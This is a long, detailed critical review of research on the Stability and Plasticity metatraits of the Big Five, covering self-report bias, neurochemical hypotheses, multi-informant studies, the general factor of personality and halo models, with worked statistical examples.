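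In Schimmack's version, the path from Stability to conformity rose to 1.124. Because his model treats the metatraits as independent, this implies that Stability explains more than 100% of the variance in conformity, which is impossible (although the confidence interval included 1). He attributes the problem to the original model's assumption that Agreeableness, Conscientiousness and Neuroticism are linked to conformity only through what they share. When he let each trait have its own effect, the model fitted slightly better, and the effect of Stability through the three traits was .61. Schimmack reports this as 27% of the variance, but .61 squared is .37, or 37%. About 28% remained unexplained, so with the corrected figure about 35% comes from what is specific to the individual traits.

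### A self-report of virtue

All of this evidence comes from people who described their own personalities and then their own morals, so high scorers on the conformity scales may have been exaggerating. DeYoung and colleagues anticipated this objection and cited earlier research to defend the scales. If high scorers were mostly exaggerating, correcting for their scores should bring self-ratings closer to observers' ratings, but in two studies it tended to push them further apart. Correcting for the scores also doesn't seem to help personality tests predict job performance. Older experiments found that high scorers were more easily influenced by other people's expectations.

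This is decent evidence that the scales don't measure only self-flattery. But if the answers are honest, they overlap with the traits that are supposed to predict them. Of the 30 facets of the NEO PI-R, Straightforwardness correlated most strongly with Impression Management, at .54. This facet of Agreeableness is largely about honesty, so the correlation mainly shows that people who call themselves honest also say they don't lie. Tender-Mindedness, another facet of Agreeableness, had no significant relation to either conformity scale.

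The Agreeableness scale of the NEO PI-R also shows signs of overlap with Impression Management. The scale loaded .34 on Stability when DeYoung and colleagues analysed that questionnaire by itself. If Stability were the only link, the scale could correlate at most .34 with Impression Management, but the actual correlation was .42. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, though the result for Straightforwardness makes a direct link more likely.

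If participants exaggerated their answers, the study has a different problem, because the same exaggeration affects both the predictors and the outcome. DeYoung and colleagues cite research by Paulhus and John that distinguishes exaggerating one's abilities from exaggerating one's morals. Moral exaggeration would raise Agreeableness and Conscientiousness scores and lower Neuroticism scores, with little effect on Extraversion or Openness, which matches the pattern in the data. On Replication Index, Schimmack criticizes the team for not treating the finding as evidence of response bias.

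Also, breaking minor rules is different from standing up to a group. Someone who never lies or litters may be the only person to object at a meeting. The study supports a link between calling oneself calm, kind and reliable and denying minor misdeeds. Showing that Stability predicts conformity would require a different outcome measure, such as behaviour under group pressure or reports from people who know the participant.

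### Restraint, activity and other outcomes

Conformity is one of several outcomes that researchers have compared with the metatraits. DeYoung sensibly counts an outcome only if it relates mainly to the metatrait and not to just one of the Big Five traits within it. He reports that Hirsh, DeYoung and Peterson developed a way to test this in 2009 and applied it to reports of how often people did each of 400 things. Stability was linked almost entirely to doing things less often, such as losing one's temper, using drugs or alcohol and going without sleep, while Plasticity was linked almost entirely to doing things more often, such as going to public lectures and telling jokes.

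This division into restraint and activity is the clearest evidence that the two metatraits differ in kind. It also doesn't follow simply from how the traits are defined, since Extraversion questionnaires do not ask about lectures, for example. However, people's general way of answering could produce part of the pattern. Someone who tends to answer "often" will report more of nearly every act, and if such people also describe themselves as lively and curious, Plasticity will correlate positively with nearly every act. The data also cannot fully separate restraint from the wish to look good, because the acts linked to low Stability are mostly ones people would rather not admit.

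In a 2011 study by Wilt, Olson and McAdams, which DeYoung cites, people described memorable scenes from their lives, a task less like a questionnaire. Those high in Stability described fewer threats, and those high in Plasticity tended to describe episodes of exploration. DeYoung also reports a 2008 study of adolescent boys in which Plasticity predicted delinquency, hyperactivity and drug use, but only after the researchers controlled for Stability and intelligence. Low Stability was the main predictor of such problems. Plasticity's link to conformity also appeared only after controlling for Stability, and such results depend on how well the researchers measured Stability.

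The evidence on creativity is closer to a restatement of the theory than a test of it. DeYoung reports that the questionnaire items tied specifically to Plasticity include one about coming up with new and different ideas. But he already defines Openness/Intellect as centered on creativity and innovation, so agreeing with that item is part of having the trait. A test would need to use original work judged by other people and show that Extraversion improves on the prediction from Openness/Intellect alone.

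Some outcomes don't follow the metatraits at all. On Replication Index, Schimmack cites a 2010 study by Hirsh in which Agreeableness, Conscientiousness and Neuroticism were all associated with more concern for the environment. Stability can't explain that combination, because higher Stability should raise the first two traits and lower Neuroticism. Something specific to Neuroticism, at least, must matter here. Schimmack goes further and argues that outcomes can never validate the metatraits. He is right that an outcome related to all three Stability traits could reflect three separate effects. But separate effects would be a less plausible explanation if many outcomes were related to the three traits in proportion to their loadings on Stability, a pattern that Hirsh's result doesn't fit.

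Differences between people may also tell us little about how the traits work within one person. A 2010 study by Beckman, Wood and Minbashian, which DeYoung discusses, found that managers felt more neurotic when they were acting more conscientiously, even though the more conscientious managers were, as usual, less neurotic than the others. DeYoung tentatively suggests that working hard towards a goal makes threats to it more noticeable, while over a longer period conscientious people avoid many of the failures that cause distress. He also suggests that high Neuroticism may disrupt conscientious work. Such influences would make the traits change together over the years even without a shared cause like Stability, so finding that they do would not, by itself, confirm a metatrait.

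A more recent paper by DeYoung, Chou, Tai and Mlačić addresses a different issue, whether the two factors are artifacts of measurement. In *Stability and Plasticity*, a notice from the University of Minnesota, Pham describes an analysis of self-ratings, peer ratings and data from more than one culture that found strong evidence that the metatraits are more than artifacts. The notice gives no figures, so the strength of the evidence is hard to judge. Even if the analysis fully succeeded, it would show that the factors exist, not that one protects goals and the other creates them.

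### Serotonin and dopamine

DeYoung and colleagues proposed in 2002 that differences in serotonin function contribute to Stability and differences in dopamine function contribute to Plasticity. They allowed that other brain systems might also contribute. Their study measured neither chemical, so the argument rested on earlier research.

The evidence on serotonin came largely from studies of unusual groups. Researchers had found low levels of a serotonin breakdown product in people with long histories of aggression, people with poor impulse control, violent offenders and children who were cruel to animals. They had also linked low serotonin activity to violent suicide attempts. Drugs that increase serotonin activity relieve depression and anxiety, and tryptophan, from which the body makes serotonin, reduced aggression in very aggressive psychiatric patients. Together these findings involve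 low Agreeableness, low Conscientiousness and high Neuroticism. But a finding about violent offenders may not apply to the difference between a fairly patient person and a very patient one, and none of this research examined what the three traits have in common.

The evidence of a link to dopamine is better for Extraversion than for Openness/Intellect. Dopamine drives the pursuit of rewards, and DeYoung cites several studies in which drugs that act on dopamine affected extraverts and introverts differently. He expects the link to be stronger for the assertive side of Extraversion than for its sociable, cheerful side, which he connects with the brain's own opiates. For Openness/Intellect, the 2002 paper cited research linking dopamine in the front of the brain to flexible thinking. The most relevant finding concerned latent inhibition, the tendency to ignore things that previously proved irrelevant.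 Both extraverts and open people show less of it, and more dopamine activity also reduces it. This links both Plasticity traits to dopamine only indirectly, through behaviour that other processes may also affect.

Wright, Creswell and colleagues (2019) directly tested the serotonin hypothesis in *Neurobiological Functioning and the Personality-Trait Hierarchy*. They used the release of the hormone prolactin as an index of how responsive the brain's serotonin system is, and their preferred model linked this response to Stability. The model's path runs from Stability to the hormone, though in theory the cause should run from the serotonin system to the trait.

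Schimmack reanalysed the data, which the team had posted online, and set out his objections on Replication Index. He first fitted a model without Stability, in which the Big Five were independent and the scales overlapped slightly in content. The hormone response was significantly related only to Conscientiousness. Its link with Agreeableness was in the expected direction but not significant (P = .089), and its link with Neuroticism was weaker still (P = .474). When he restored Stability and added a direct path between Conscientiousness and the hormone response, the link between Stability and the response was no longer significant.

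The second result is weaker evidence than it seems. Conscientiousness is part of what defines Stability, so the new model must divide one modest association between two overlapping paths, and either could lose significance even if both were real. The Neuroticism result is more damaging because DeYoung holds that low Neuroticism is the strongest indicator of Stability when several people do the rating. A cause of Stability should therefore be most clearly associated with Neuroticism, but that association was the weakest.

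The effect is also small. In Schimmack's model, the hormone response has links of .19 with Conscientiousness and .10 with Agreeableness, so it can account for a correlation of .19 × .10, or about .02, between them. The observed correlation was .20 or more in all three datasets compared earlier. The hormone response is only a rough measure of serotonin function, so the true links would be larger. But even if it correlated just .5 with serotonin function, the two links would double and their product would rise to only about .08. Schimmack calls the study inconclusive and compatible with many theories. At most, it suggests that serotonin explains a small part of why kind people also tend to be reliable, and it provides little evidence that serotonin connects either trait to being calm.

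## Do the two factors appear when several people rate the same person?

Most of the correlations behind Stability and Plasticity come from one informant per person, usually the person himself, so halo could produce them even if the traits are unrelated. A friend who rates the same person does not share that person's self-flattering bias, so researchers in multi-informant studies have several people rate each person and look for what the ratings have in common.

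### The case for a second informant

The reasoning rests on three premises:

1. If two traits go together in people, someone who is high in one will tend to be high in the other.
2. Informants who know a person well can judge both traits, at least roughly.
3. Different informants make unrelated mistakes about the same person.

If calm people really tend to be reliable, wives' ratings of their husbands' calmness should correlate with colleagues' ratings of the same men's reliability. If ratings of the two traits correlate only because some informants are generous and others harsh, the correlation between wives' and colleagues' ratings should be about zero, because a wife's generosity can't affect a colleague's rating.

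Suppose calmness and reliability correlate .40 in people, and every rating loads .7 on its trait. Two informants' ratings of calmness then correlate .7 × .7 = .49. One informant's rating of calmness correlates .7 × .4 × .7, or about .20, with the other's rating of reliability. When the same informant supplies both ratings, the informant's generosity might add .15, raising the correlation to .35. A researcher with one informant per person would see only the .35 and couldn't tell how much of it came from the informant's generosity.

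The main objection is that informants may disagree and all be right. Suppose a man is calm and punctual at work but irritable and careless at home. His colleague rates him high on calmness and reliability, and his wife rates him low on both. The two traits do go together in his behaviour, since he shows both at work and neither at home. But researchers who rely on agreement between informants will attribute the connection to the informants, and so underestimate the real correlation.

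DeYoung reviewed a manuscript by Anusic, Schimmack and colleagues that attributed 60 to 80% of the correlations in one informant's ratings to biases specific to that informant. He thought this was probably an overestimate. In the review, which he later posted on Replication Index, he cited research in which adding a second informant improved predictions, which means that each informant had picked up something true that the other had missed.

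The method can also err in the opposite direction. Friends trade stories, and some of them may have adopted a man's own view of himself. They would then make the same mistakes, and the method would count these as part of his personality. Informants may also agree mainly about traits that are easy to see. A bad temper is more visible than private worry, and it is the part of Neuroticism closest to low Agreeableness. If they agree mostly about temper, Neuroticism and Agreeableness may look more closely related than they are.

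Adding informants also doesn't help with items that blend two traits, such as "adventurous", because the blend is the same for every informant. Only tests of individual items can deal with that problem.

### Separating the traits from the informants

The statistical method dates to 1959, when Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Personality researchers often treat each informant as a method. *A multigroup multitrait-multimethod study in two countries* (Şimşek, Koydemir and Schütz, 2012) is a good example because it includes the whole matrix. In this study, 223 students, 151 in Germany and 72 in Turkey, rated themselves on the Big Five Inventory and each named two people who knew them well. About two thirds of these informants were close friends and the rest were family members.

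Three informants rating five traits produce 15 scores and 105 correlations between them. Fifteen are between two informants' ratings of the same trait and measure agreement. Another 30 are between one informant's ratings of different traits, which halo can inflate. The remaining 60 are between one informant's rating of one trait and another informant's rating of a different trait.

The model has a factor for each trait, which influences all three informants' ratings of that trait. The rest of each score, the residual, includes the informant's bias, private knowledge and chance error. The model allows one informant's residuals to correlate across traits, but not the residuals of different informants. If a student flatters herself on all five traits, for example, the effect goes into the residuals of her self-ratings. The correlations between the trait factors therefore depend mainly on the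 60 correlations between one informant's rating of a trait and another informant's rating of a different trait.

The table shows how this works out. The third and fourth columns average the correlations that Şimşek and colleagues published for the German students, and the last column gives the model's estimates of the correlations between the traits themselves, for both countries together. Neuroticism is again reversed. (In the published matrix, the second informants' correlation between Conscientiousness and Neuroticism is positive, unlike that of every other group of informants. The averages assume a missing minus sign.)

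| Pair of traits | Metatrait the pair would share | Same informant rates both | Different informants | Estimate for the traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and Emotional Stability | Stability | .44 | .27 | .53 |
| A and C | Stability | .28 | .16 | .38 |
| C and Emotional Stability | Stability | .22 | .11 | .28 |
| E and O | Plasticity | .39 | .18 | .43 |
| E and Emotional Stability | none | .22 | .10 | .16 |
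| E and A | none | .20 | .07 | .17 |
| O and A | none | .16 | .05 | .09 |
| O and C | none | .14 | .02 | .02 |
| E and C | none | .09 | .02 | .01 |
| O and Emotional Stability | none | .08 | .04 | .00 |

All ten correlations between the Big Five traits are smaller when different informants supply the two ratings. The average falls from .33 to .18 for the four pairs within a metatrait, and from .15 to .05 for the other six. A drop in every pair is what one would expect if halo inflates the correlations between one informant's ratings, though accurate impressions that other informants don't share could contribute too.

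The pattern is also clearer across informants. When one informant rates both traits, Extraversion and Emotional Stability correlate as strongly as Conscientiousness and Emotional Stability. When different informants rate the two traits, the four pairs that share a factor in the two-factor account have the four largest correlations. The sample is small, and the smallest of these four correlations is .11, while the largest of the others is .10. But the average difference between the two groups is large relative to the correlations themselves.

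The estimates in the last column are larger than the correlations across informants because informants judge traits imperfectly, which weakens every correlation between their ratings. The model corrects for this using how well informants agree on each trait. The German informants' ratings correlated .51 on average for Agreeableness and .55 for Neuroticism. Dividing the observed .27 by the geometric mean of those two figures, .53, gives about .51, close to the model's estimate of .53. Removing the informants' influence therefore doesn't have to make a correlation smaller than it was in one person's ratings, because bias inflates that correlation while error weakens it, and either effect can be stronger.

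The estimates for the four pairs of traits within the same metatrait average about .41, the same as in the 2010 meta-analysis by van der Linden and colleagues, which also corrected for measurement error. The six pairs that combine a Stability trait with a Plasticity trait average .08, against .25 in the meta-analysis. The comparison is rough because the samples and questionnaires differ, but it suggests that using several informants mainly shrinks the correlations between Stability and Plasticity traits. Şimşek and colleagues accordingly found only a small, nonsignificant correlation between the two metatraits.

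### One factor, two factors or none

Şimşek and colleagues compared the models using chi-square, a measure of misfit that should be close to the model's degrees of freedom if the model is right. When all ten trait correlations were free to vary, chi-square was 58 in Turkey and 74 in Germany, with 55 degrees of freedom. When they forced all ten to be zero, it rose to 120 and 117, with 65 degrees of freedom. The traits therefore correlated, even though different people rated them.

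The two-factor model describes the ten correlations among the Big Five with five unknowns: three Stability loadings, one loading shared by Extraversion and Openness, and the correlation between the metatraits. Its chi-square was 64 in Turkey and 75 in Germany, with 60 degrees of freedom, so it fit about as well as a model that leaves all ten correlations free. But with samples of 72 and 151 people, a moderately wrong model could also have passed this test.

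A model with one general factor did much worse, with chi-squares of 116 and 109, but these figures make it look worse than it is. A general factor has five loadings, so the model should have had 60 degrees of freedom. Şimşek and colleagues report 63, so they must have imposed three restrictions that the idea of a general factor doesn't require. The Turkish result also looks wrong, since a chi-square of 116 is barely better than the 120 for a model with no correlations at all. Agreeableness, Conscientiousness and Emotional Stability correlated strongly in Turkey, and a general factor with free loadings could have reproduced at least those three correlations.

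The estimates in the table allow a fairer test, using the comparison of products that ruled out a lone general factor in the 2010 meta-analysis. A–C times E–O is .38 × .43 = .16, but A–E times C–O is only .17 × .02 = .003. A general factor alone can't account for both the strong link between Extraversion and Openness and their near-zero links with Conscientiousness. So the conclusion holds even though the comparison was unfair.

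The model needed some adjustments to fit both countries. The loadings of the Neuroticism ratings differed between them, and one loading in the Turkish sample exceeded 1, an improper solution that Şimşek and colleagues fixed with an extra constraint. They report that Agreeableness had the strongest loading on Stability and Emotional Stability the weakest. The trait correlations in the table imply loadings of about .85 for Agreeableness, .62 for Emotional Stability and .45 for Conscientiousness, which would make Conscientiousness the weakest instead. The sample is too small to settle the order, which matters for what Stability means.

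### The study that found no correlations

The best evidence against the metatraits came earlier, from a 2004 study by Biesanz and West. The traits correlated in 339 people's repeated self-ratings, but not when they combined ratings from the people themselves, their peers and their parents.

The contrast is informative because only the source of the ratings changed. A person's self-ratings from different months reflect his personality, but also any lasting tendency to flatter himself. The overlap between his own ratings and those of his friend and his mother should mostly reflect his personality. The obvious conclusion is that the traits are correlated in how people see themselves, but not in their actual personalities.

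DeYoung thought that Biesanz and West did not find the two factors because their informants, who rated people on single adjectives, agreed too little. In his 2006 study of 490 people from the general community, four informants rated each person. When he modelled each trait as what the informants shared, the Big Five correlated and formed the two expected factors. He also compared two questionnaires, the Big Five Inventory, which uses short phrases, and the Mini-Markers, which uses single adjectives. He predicted that informants would agree less about single adjectives, and that lower agreement would go with weaker correlations between traits and a less coherent pair of factors. The results supported this prediction.

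Informants might agree less about adjectives because adjectives leave more room for interpretation than phrases such as "does a thorough job." A father asked whether his son is "careless" may think of broken plates, while a friend thinks of unpaid bills.

But low agreement shouldn't by itself make the correlation between two traits look smaller, because the model corrects for it by dividing by the agreement. Suppose the true correlation between two traits is .30. If informants agree at .50 on each trait, one informant's rating of the first trait should correlate .15 with another informant's rating of the second. If they agree at only .30, that correlation should be .09. Dividing by the agreement gives .30 in both cases.

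Low agreement makes the estimates less precise. In a sample of 339, the typical chance error in a small correlation is about .054, which becomes .11 after dividing by .50 and .18 after dividing by .30. A model with three informants averages several such correlations, so its error is smaller, but low agreement still adds to it. This imprecision can easily explain why a study fails to detect a correlation of .2 or .3. It does less to explain why the estimates would all be close to zero, because chance should push some up and others down.

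Low agreement would shrink the estimates themselves only if informants agreed about different parts of a trait when using adjectives than when using phrases. They might agree, say, that a man is talkative and tidy but not about the broader tendencies that connect his traits. DeYoung's comparison of the two questionnaires is consistent with this, because the same people and informants produced weaker correlations on the Mini-Markers. However, the questionnaires also differ in content. In an item-level analysis on Replication Index, the Big Five Inventory item about starting quarrels was mainly related to Agreeableness but also to Neuroticism and Extraversion. If the phrases blend more traits than the adjectives do, they could produce both the stronger correlations and the better pair of factors without any effect of agreement.

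Mõttus et al. put the typical correlation between self-ratings and ratings by well-informed acquaintances at .39 to .62 for the Big Five. In *Validation of the Five-Factor Model of Personality Across Instruments and Observers*, McCrae and Costa used adjectives and found correlations of .25 to .62 between the self-ratings of 275 adults and the averages of their peers' ratings. So adjectives don't always produce poor agreement, though .25 is well below the usual range. McCrae and Costa had 738 peer ratings, between two and three per person on average. Averaging several peers' ratings tends to raise agreement, so the same adjectives would probably have produced lower correlations with a single peer.

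DeYoung's explanation is plausible, but it depends on both the low agreement and an account of why that lowered the estimates. Schimmack raised a different doubt about the 2006 results on Replication Index, noting that the correlations in DeYoung's sample were not typical of the Big Five Inventory. In DeYoung's self-ratings, Neuroticism correlated -.36 with Agreeableness and -.31 with Conscientiousness, and Extraversion correlated .25 with Openness. In the online sample that supplied the earlier Big Five Inventory figures, the same correlations were -.28, -.23 and .18. The fourth correlation that matters for the metatraits, between Agreeableness and Conscientiousness, was almost the same in both samples (.24 and .25). With 490 people, a difference of .08 is a little under twice the standard error, so any one of these gaps could be due to chance. It is less likely that all three are, but even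 the lower correlations are not close to zero.

### Pooling the studies

Single studies with a few hundred people can't settle this, since much depends on correlations of about .1. *Separating Method Factors and Higher Order Traits of the Big Five* (Chang, Connelly and Geeza, 2012) combined multi-informant results in a meta-analysis. Pooling reduces chance error and makes the outcome less dependent on any one questionnaire, set of informants or country.

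The meta-analysis found that ratings from a single informant inflate the correlations between the Big Five, and that modest correlations remain once this inflation is removed. The remaining correlations contradict the 2004 result, but they are weaker than Digman's single-informant data had suggested, which leaves less for the metatraits to explain. On Replication Index, DeYoung described the meta-analysis as much more extensive than his own study and concluded from it that the two factors "are real but relatively weak".

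Schimmack replied that in such studies many correlations between different traits rated by different informants are close to zero. This is true, but it is a weak objection to the two-factor account, at least in DeYoung's later version, where Stability and Plasticity are nearly uncorrelated. In that version, six of the ten trait pairs should have correlations near zero once the informants' influence is removed, and in the German data those six range from .02 to .10. The objection would be serious if the other four were also near zero, as they apparently were for Biesanz and West.

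The near-zero correlations are a much bigger problem for a general factor. If one factor influenced all five traits, all ten correlations should remain when different informants rate the traits. Chang and colleagues found no support for a general factor, while the two-factor model fitted acceptably. Şimşek and colleagues had read the meta-analysis before running their own test. They predicted the same result and found it.

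### Is Stability more than Emotional Stability?

Chang and colleagues also found that Stability overlapped considerably with Emotional Stability, and Plasticity with Extraversion. This is awkward for the two-factor model, because a metatrait that is nearly the same as one of the Big Five may be unnecessary. Without it, the remaining correlations would need another explanation, such as Schimmack's suggestion that bad moods directly affect kindness.

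How much a trait overlaps with Stability depends on its loading. If Emotional Stability loaded .9 on Stability, the two would share 81% of their variance, and you could learn most of what there is to know about a person's score on one from their score on the other. If it loaded .6, they would share 36%, and Stability would differ from any of its three traits.

If Emotional Stability alone, rather than a metatrait, explained why Agreeableness and Conscientiousness correlate, their correlation would equal the product of their correlations with Emotional Stability. In the estimates from Germany and Turkey, that product is .53 × .28, or .15, well below the actual correlation of .38.

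Agreeableness better accounts for the correlation between the other two traits. The product of its correlations with them is .20 (.53 × .38), and the actual correlation between Emotional Stability and Conscientiousness is .28. With 223 people, that difference could easily be chance. In this study, Agreeableness could therefore replace Stability with little loss, whereas in the meta-analysis the natural replacement would be Emotional Stability.

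The disagreement over the dominant trait isn't limited to these two. Emotional Stability was the strongest indicator of Stability in DeYoung's 2006 study, as in the meta-analysis. Şimşek and colleagues also cite a 2006 twin study by Jang and colleagues in which alpha consisted mainly of Neuroticism and Conscientiousness, without Agreeableness. Some of this is surely chance, and the meta-analysis deserves more weight than any one sample. But if Stability protects goals from disruption, as the theory holds, its central trait should not change from study to study.

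Plasticity is harder to estimate, because its loadings depend on the ratio of two small correlations with a Stability trait. Using several informants makes those correlations even smaller and the ratio less reliable. With Agreeableness as the Stability trait and the estimates from Germany and Turkey, the squared loading of Extraversion is .43 × .17 ÷ .09, or .81. This gives loadings of .90 for Extraversion and .48 for Openness, so Plasticity would be almost the same as Extraversion. With Conscientiousness instead, the loadings are .46 for Extraversion and .93 for Openness, so Plasticity would be almost the same as Openness. With Emotional Stability, the loadings can't be calculated because the divisor is zero.

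Şimşek and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that Extraversion and Openness load equally on Plasticity, which makes both loadings about .66. This is reasonable when the data can't determine the loadings separately, but it prevents their study from revealing any overlap between Plasticity and Extraversion. A meta-analysis provides more precise correlations, but these can't determine the separate loadings if the metatraits are truly unrelated.

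### Substance and artifact together

In 2008, McCrae and colleagues tested whether alpha and beta reflect substance (heritable traits), artifact (evaluative bias) or both. They fitted models of each possibility to an existing twin study from several countries, American studies with more than one observer, and new German twin data collected with more than one method.

Twin studies provide another kind of check. Each twin rates only themselves, so one twin's vanity can't affect the other's answers. If one twin's Agreeableness still correlates with the other's Conscientiousness, and the correlation is stronger in identical than in fraternal pairs, some of the same genes probably influence both traits. But a tendency to flatter oneself might also be partly genetic, in which case it would look like a heritable metatrait.

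In all the analyses, the artifact models fitted better than the substance models, and the models with both fitted slightly better still. McCrae and colleagues measured fit with the RMSEA, which takes account of how many unknowns a model uses, so adding substance to the artifact models improved fit slightly even after allowing for the extra complexity. They recommended that biologists look for the causes of the Big Five and their facets before those of alpha and beta, especially when a study uses only one method of measurement.

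We can infer less about the size of the metatraits from this ranking than it may seem, because an artifact model would probably rank first even if the metatraits were real but weak. Leaving bias out of a model worsens its fit to every set of ratings from a single informant, while leaving out the metatraits worsens its fit only to a few modest correlations between informants. In the German averages in the table, bias, or at least what the informant adds, affects all ten correlations, but only four stay well above zero across informants.

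The recommendation is still sensible. If serotonin were related to Stability, and Stability explained only a modest part of Agreeableness, Conscientiousness and Neuroticism, a study would need a very large sample to detect the relationship. A study that measures one trait well is more likely to succeed.

Mõttus et al. (2018), citing McCrae and colleagues among others, suggested that higher-order traits may show lower agreement between informants and lower heritability, which would make the metatraits less like ordinary traits than the Big Five are. The German data don't support the suggestion about agreement. Informants' ratings of the same trait correlated .52 on average, so about half of what one informant reported was shared with the others. The four correlations that define the metatraits averaged .33 within one informant and .18 across informants, so 54% of the correlation carried over.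 Informants therefore agreed about which traits go together roughly as well as they agreed about the traits. For the other six pairs, only about a third of the correlation carried over. However, one sample of 151 students can't rule out lower agreement in general, and it has no data on heritability.

### Evidence since 2012

*Higher Order Structure of Personality and Mental Health* (2013) tested the two-factor model with statistical controls instead of additional informants. Its two studies, of 878 and 467 people, controlled for general mood and shared method. The results supported the model with and without the controls, but the controls lowered the high correlation between Stability and Plasticity. This fits the German and Turkish results, in which the two metatraits were nearly unrelated. Statistical controls are weaker evidence than a second informant because they can remove only the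 biases researchers thought to measure.

The two metatraits are sometimes correlated when other people do some of the rating. Şimşek and colleagues cite a 2011 study of adolescents by Slobodskaya, which used self-ratings and informants' ratings and found a slight positive correlation between the metatraits. A general factor needs a positive correlation to explain, so whether the true value is zero or slightly higher matters a good deal for that factor, but very little for the existence of the two metatraits.

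DeYoung has also looked for the metatraits in items that don't belong to any single Big Five trait. He reported on Replication Index that one set of items correlated substantially, and about equally, with all three Stability traits in both self-ratings and peer ratings, and that another set correlated with both Extraversion and Openness. The peer ratings make self-flattery a less likely explanation. But he chose the items because they showed this pattern, so some would have shown it by chance, and testing them in a new sample would show how many.

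In the same exchange, he said he thought settling the matter would require self-ratings and peer ratings on an unbiased selection of personality words. He considered standard Big Five questionnaires unsuitable because their designers often chose items to keep the correlations between the traits low. If he is right, studies using these questionnaires, including most of the multi-informant studies, underestimate the metatraits. However, his argument also creates a problem for his own side, because many ordinary words blend two traits. An unbiased list would therefore restore both any real correlations that questionnaires had hidden and any that come only from the blends.

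*Are the metatraits fact or artifact?* (DeYoung, Tai and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the University of Minnesota's notice, used data closer to this description. It combined meta-analytic data with American and Croatian samples and included lexical data, meaning ratings on everyday words for personality. Peer ratings and a second language are improvements, since a bias would have to affect different informants and vocabularies in the same way to produce the same two factors. Words that blend two traits could have that effect. If Croatian and English both have many words for people who are both warm and even-tempered, Agreeableness and Emotional Stability would correlate in both countries, whoever did the rating.

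## One informant's favourable or unfavourable view, and the general factor

Stability and Plasticity are nearly unrelated when several people rate the same person, but they correlate when people rate only themselves, at .45 and .53 in the two samples of the conformity study. Musek proposed in 2007 that a single broader trait, which he called the Big One, lies above both, and Rushton and Irwing argued for the same general factor in 2008. The main alternative explanation is halo, people's generally favourable or unfavourable view of themselves, which would make the two metatraits correlate in self-ratings even if they were unrelated in personality.

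### From one correlation to a general factor

Musek repeated Digman's step one level up, looking for what the two metatraits share. As with Extraversion and Openness, one correlation isn't enough to determine two loadings, so the simplest assumption is that they are equal. Each loading is then the square root of the correlation. A correlation of .45 gives loadings of .67, and the general factor accounts for 45% of the variance in each metatrait. If Agreeableness loads .7 on Stability, it loads .7 × .67, or .47, on the general factor.

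Musek's *GFP in the Cross-Cultural Context* (2017) reports that the 2007 analysis found a strong first factor across several questionnaires and three samples. He interprets this factor as a basic disposition, probably with genetic and evolutionary roots, and reports that it is associated with well-being, life satisfaction, self-esteem and social desirability. He supports the genetic claim with a 2008 twin study by Rushton, Bons and Hur, which put the heritability of the general factor at .82. He also quotes their conclusion that genes account for half of the variance, but doesn't explain how the two figures fit together. Either figure is compatible with halo if the twins rated themselves and a tendency to think well of oneself is partly genetic.

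The chapter tests the general factor on 12 datasets from several parts of the world. A single component explained between 37 and 55% of the variance in the five scales, compared with 20% if the scales had been uncorrelated. But the general factor's apparent strength depends on how many narrower factors the analyst allows for. In the largest sample, of 51,140 people, Musek estimated that the general factor explained a .61 share of a person's total score when he allowed for three narrower factors and .36 when he allowed for two.

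Musek regards consistency across cultures as a strong argument that the factor is biological, but it is a weak argument against halo, because people everywhere may differ in how favourably they describe themselves. His most striking case fits halo better. When researchers gave the Big Five Inventory to the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon, the items did not sort into the five traits, yet the first factor explained 20.8% of the variance and the second only 5.2%. A trait above the Big Five should not be easier to find than the Big Five themselves, but a habit of answering could easily be, because it affects every item regardless of content.

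### Why DeYoung, Revelle and Wilt reject it

DeYoung argues against a general factor because the correlation between Stability and Plasticity usually disappears when several informants rate the same person, which leaves such a factor with nothing to explain. In his review on Replication Index, he proposed that the two metatraits each have real causes and that they correlate because of halo, an informant's generally favourable or unfavourable view of the person. Even if the true correlation were .10, a general factor would account for only 10% of the variance in each metatrait.

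In their slides *How important is the General Factor of Personality*, Revelle and Wilt object to the method used to find a general factor. They take 24 variables arranged in a circle, so that each one correlates positively with its neighbours and negatively with those on the opposite side. Nothing is common to all 24, and the general factor's share of the total score is .03. They then reverse the scoring of 12 variables, as one might turn "quiet" into "not quiet", so that all 24 point towards the same half of the circle. The share rises to .85. Researchers do something similar when they reverse Neuroticism so that all five traits point in the desirable direction. Revelle and Wilt answer "Probably not" to the question of whether there is a general factor of personality.

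The demonstration is a good reason to distrust a high value for the general factor's share, but it doesn't fully explain the Big Five data. If the 24 variables are evenly spaced, about a fifth of the pairs still correlate negatively after the reversal. With the Big Five, reversing one trait makes all ten correlations positive. Ten correlations can have 1,024 patterns of plus and minus signs, and reversing traits can make all ten positive in only 16 of them. Something makes all five traits correlate in self-ratings, and one possible cause is a bias in the rater. Revelle (2024), in *The seductive beauty of latent variable models*, complains more generally that psychologists tend to treat such hierarchies as real things.

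### The halo-alpha-beta model

Schimmack and his colleague Ivana Anusic first tried to show this bias without factors. They split each of the Big Five at the median, which sorted people into 32 types, and counted the people in each. Two types were much too common, one high on Neuroticism and low on everything else, and the other the reverse. Schimmack summarised them as "Good people and bad people". DeYoung, as a reviewer, replied that this was the halo effect again, and that they should model halo and Digman's two factors together.

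*The Nature and Structure of Correlations Among Big Five Ratings* (Anusic, Schimmack and colleagues, 2009) presents a model with three uncorrelated factors. Halo influences the ratings of all five traits, alpha influences Agreeableness, Conscientiousness and Neuroticism, and beta influences Extraversion and Openness. Each trait rating therefore reflects halo, one metatrait, and whatever is specific to the trait.

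That makes ten loadings to explain ten correlations, so the model's fit can't be tested, as DeYoung pointed out. The manuscript counted one more correlation than loadings, which would barely help. Anusic and colleagues therefore made all five halo loadings equal in size, with a minus sign for Neuroticism. The six correlations between a Stability trait and a Plasticity trait must then all equal the halo loading squared in size. The other four should be larger, because alpha or beta adds to them.

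In the Big Five Inventory sample from Schimmack's blog, the six correlations between a Stability trait and a Plasticity trait average .14, so the halo loading is about .38. Subtracting .14 from the four correlations within a metatrait leaves .11 for Agreeableness and Conscientiousness, .14 for Agreeableness and Emotional Stability, .09 for Conscientiousness and Emotional Stability, and only .04 for Extraversion and Openness. Halo would then account for about 60% of the average correlation within a metatrait, at the low end of the 60 to 80% that Anusic and colleagues estimated for bias in one informant's ratings.

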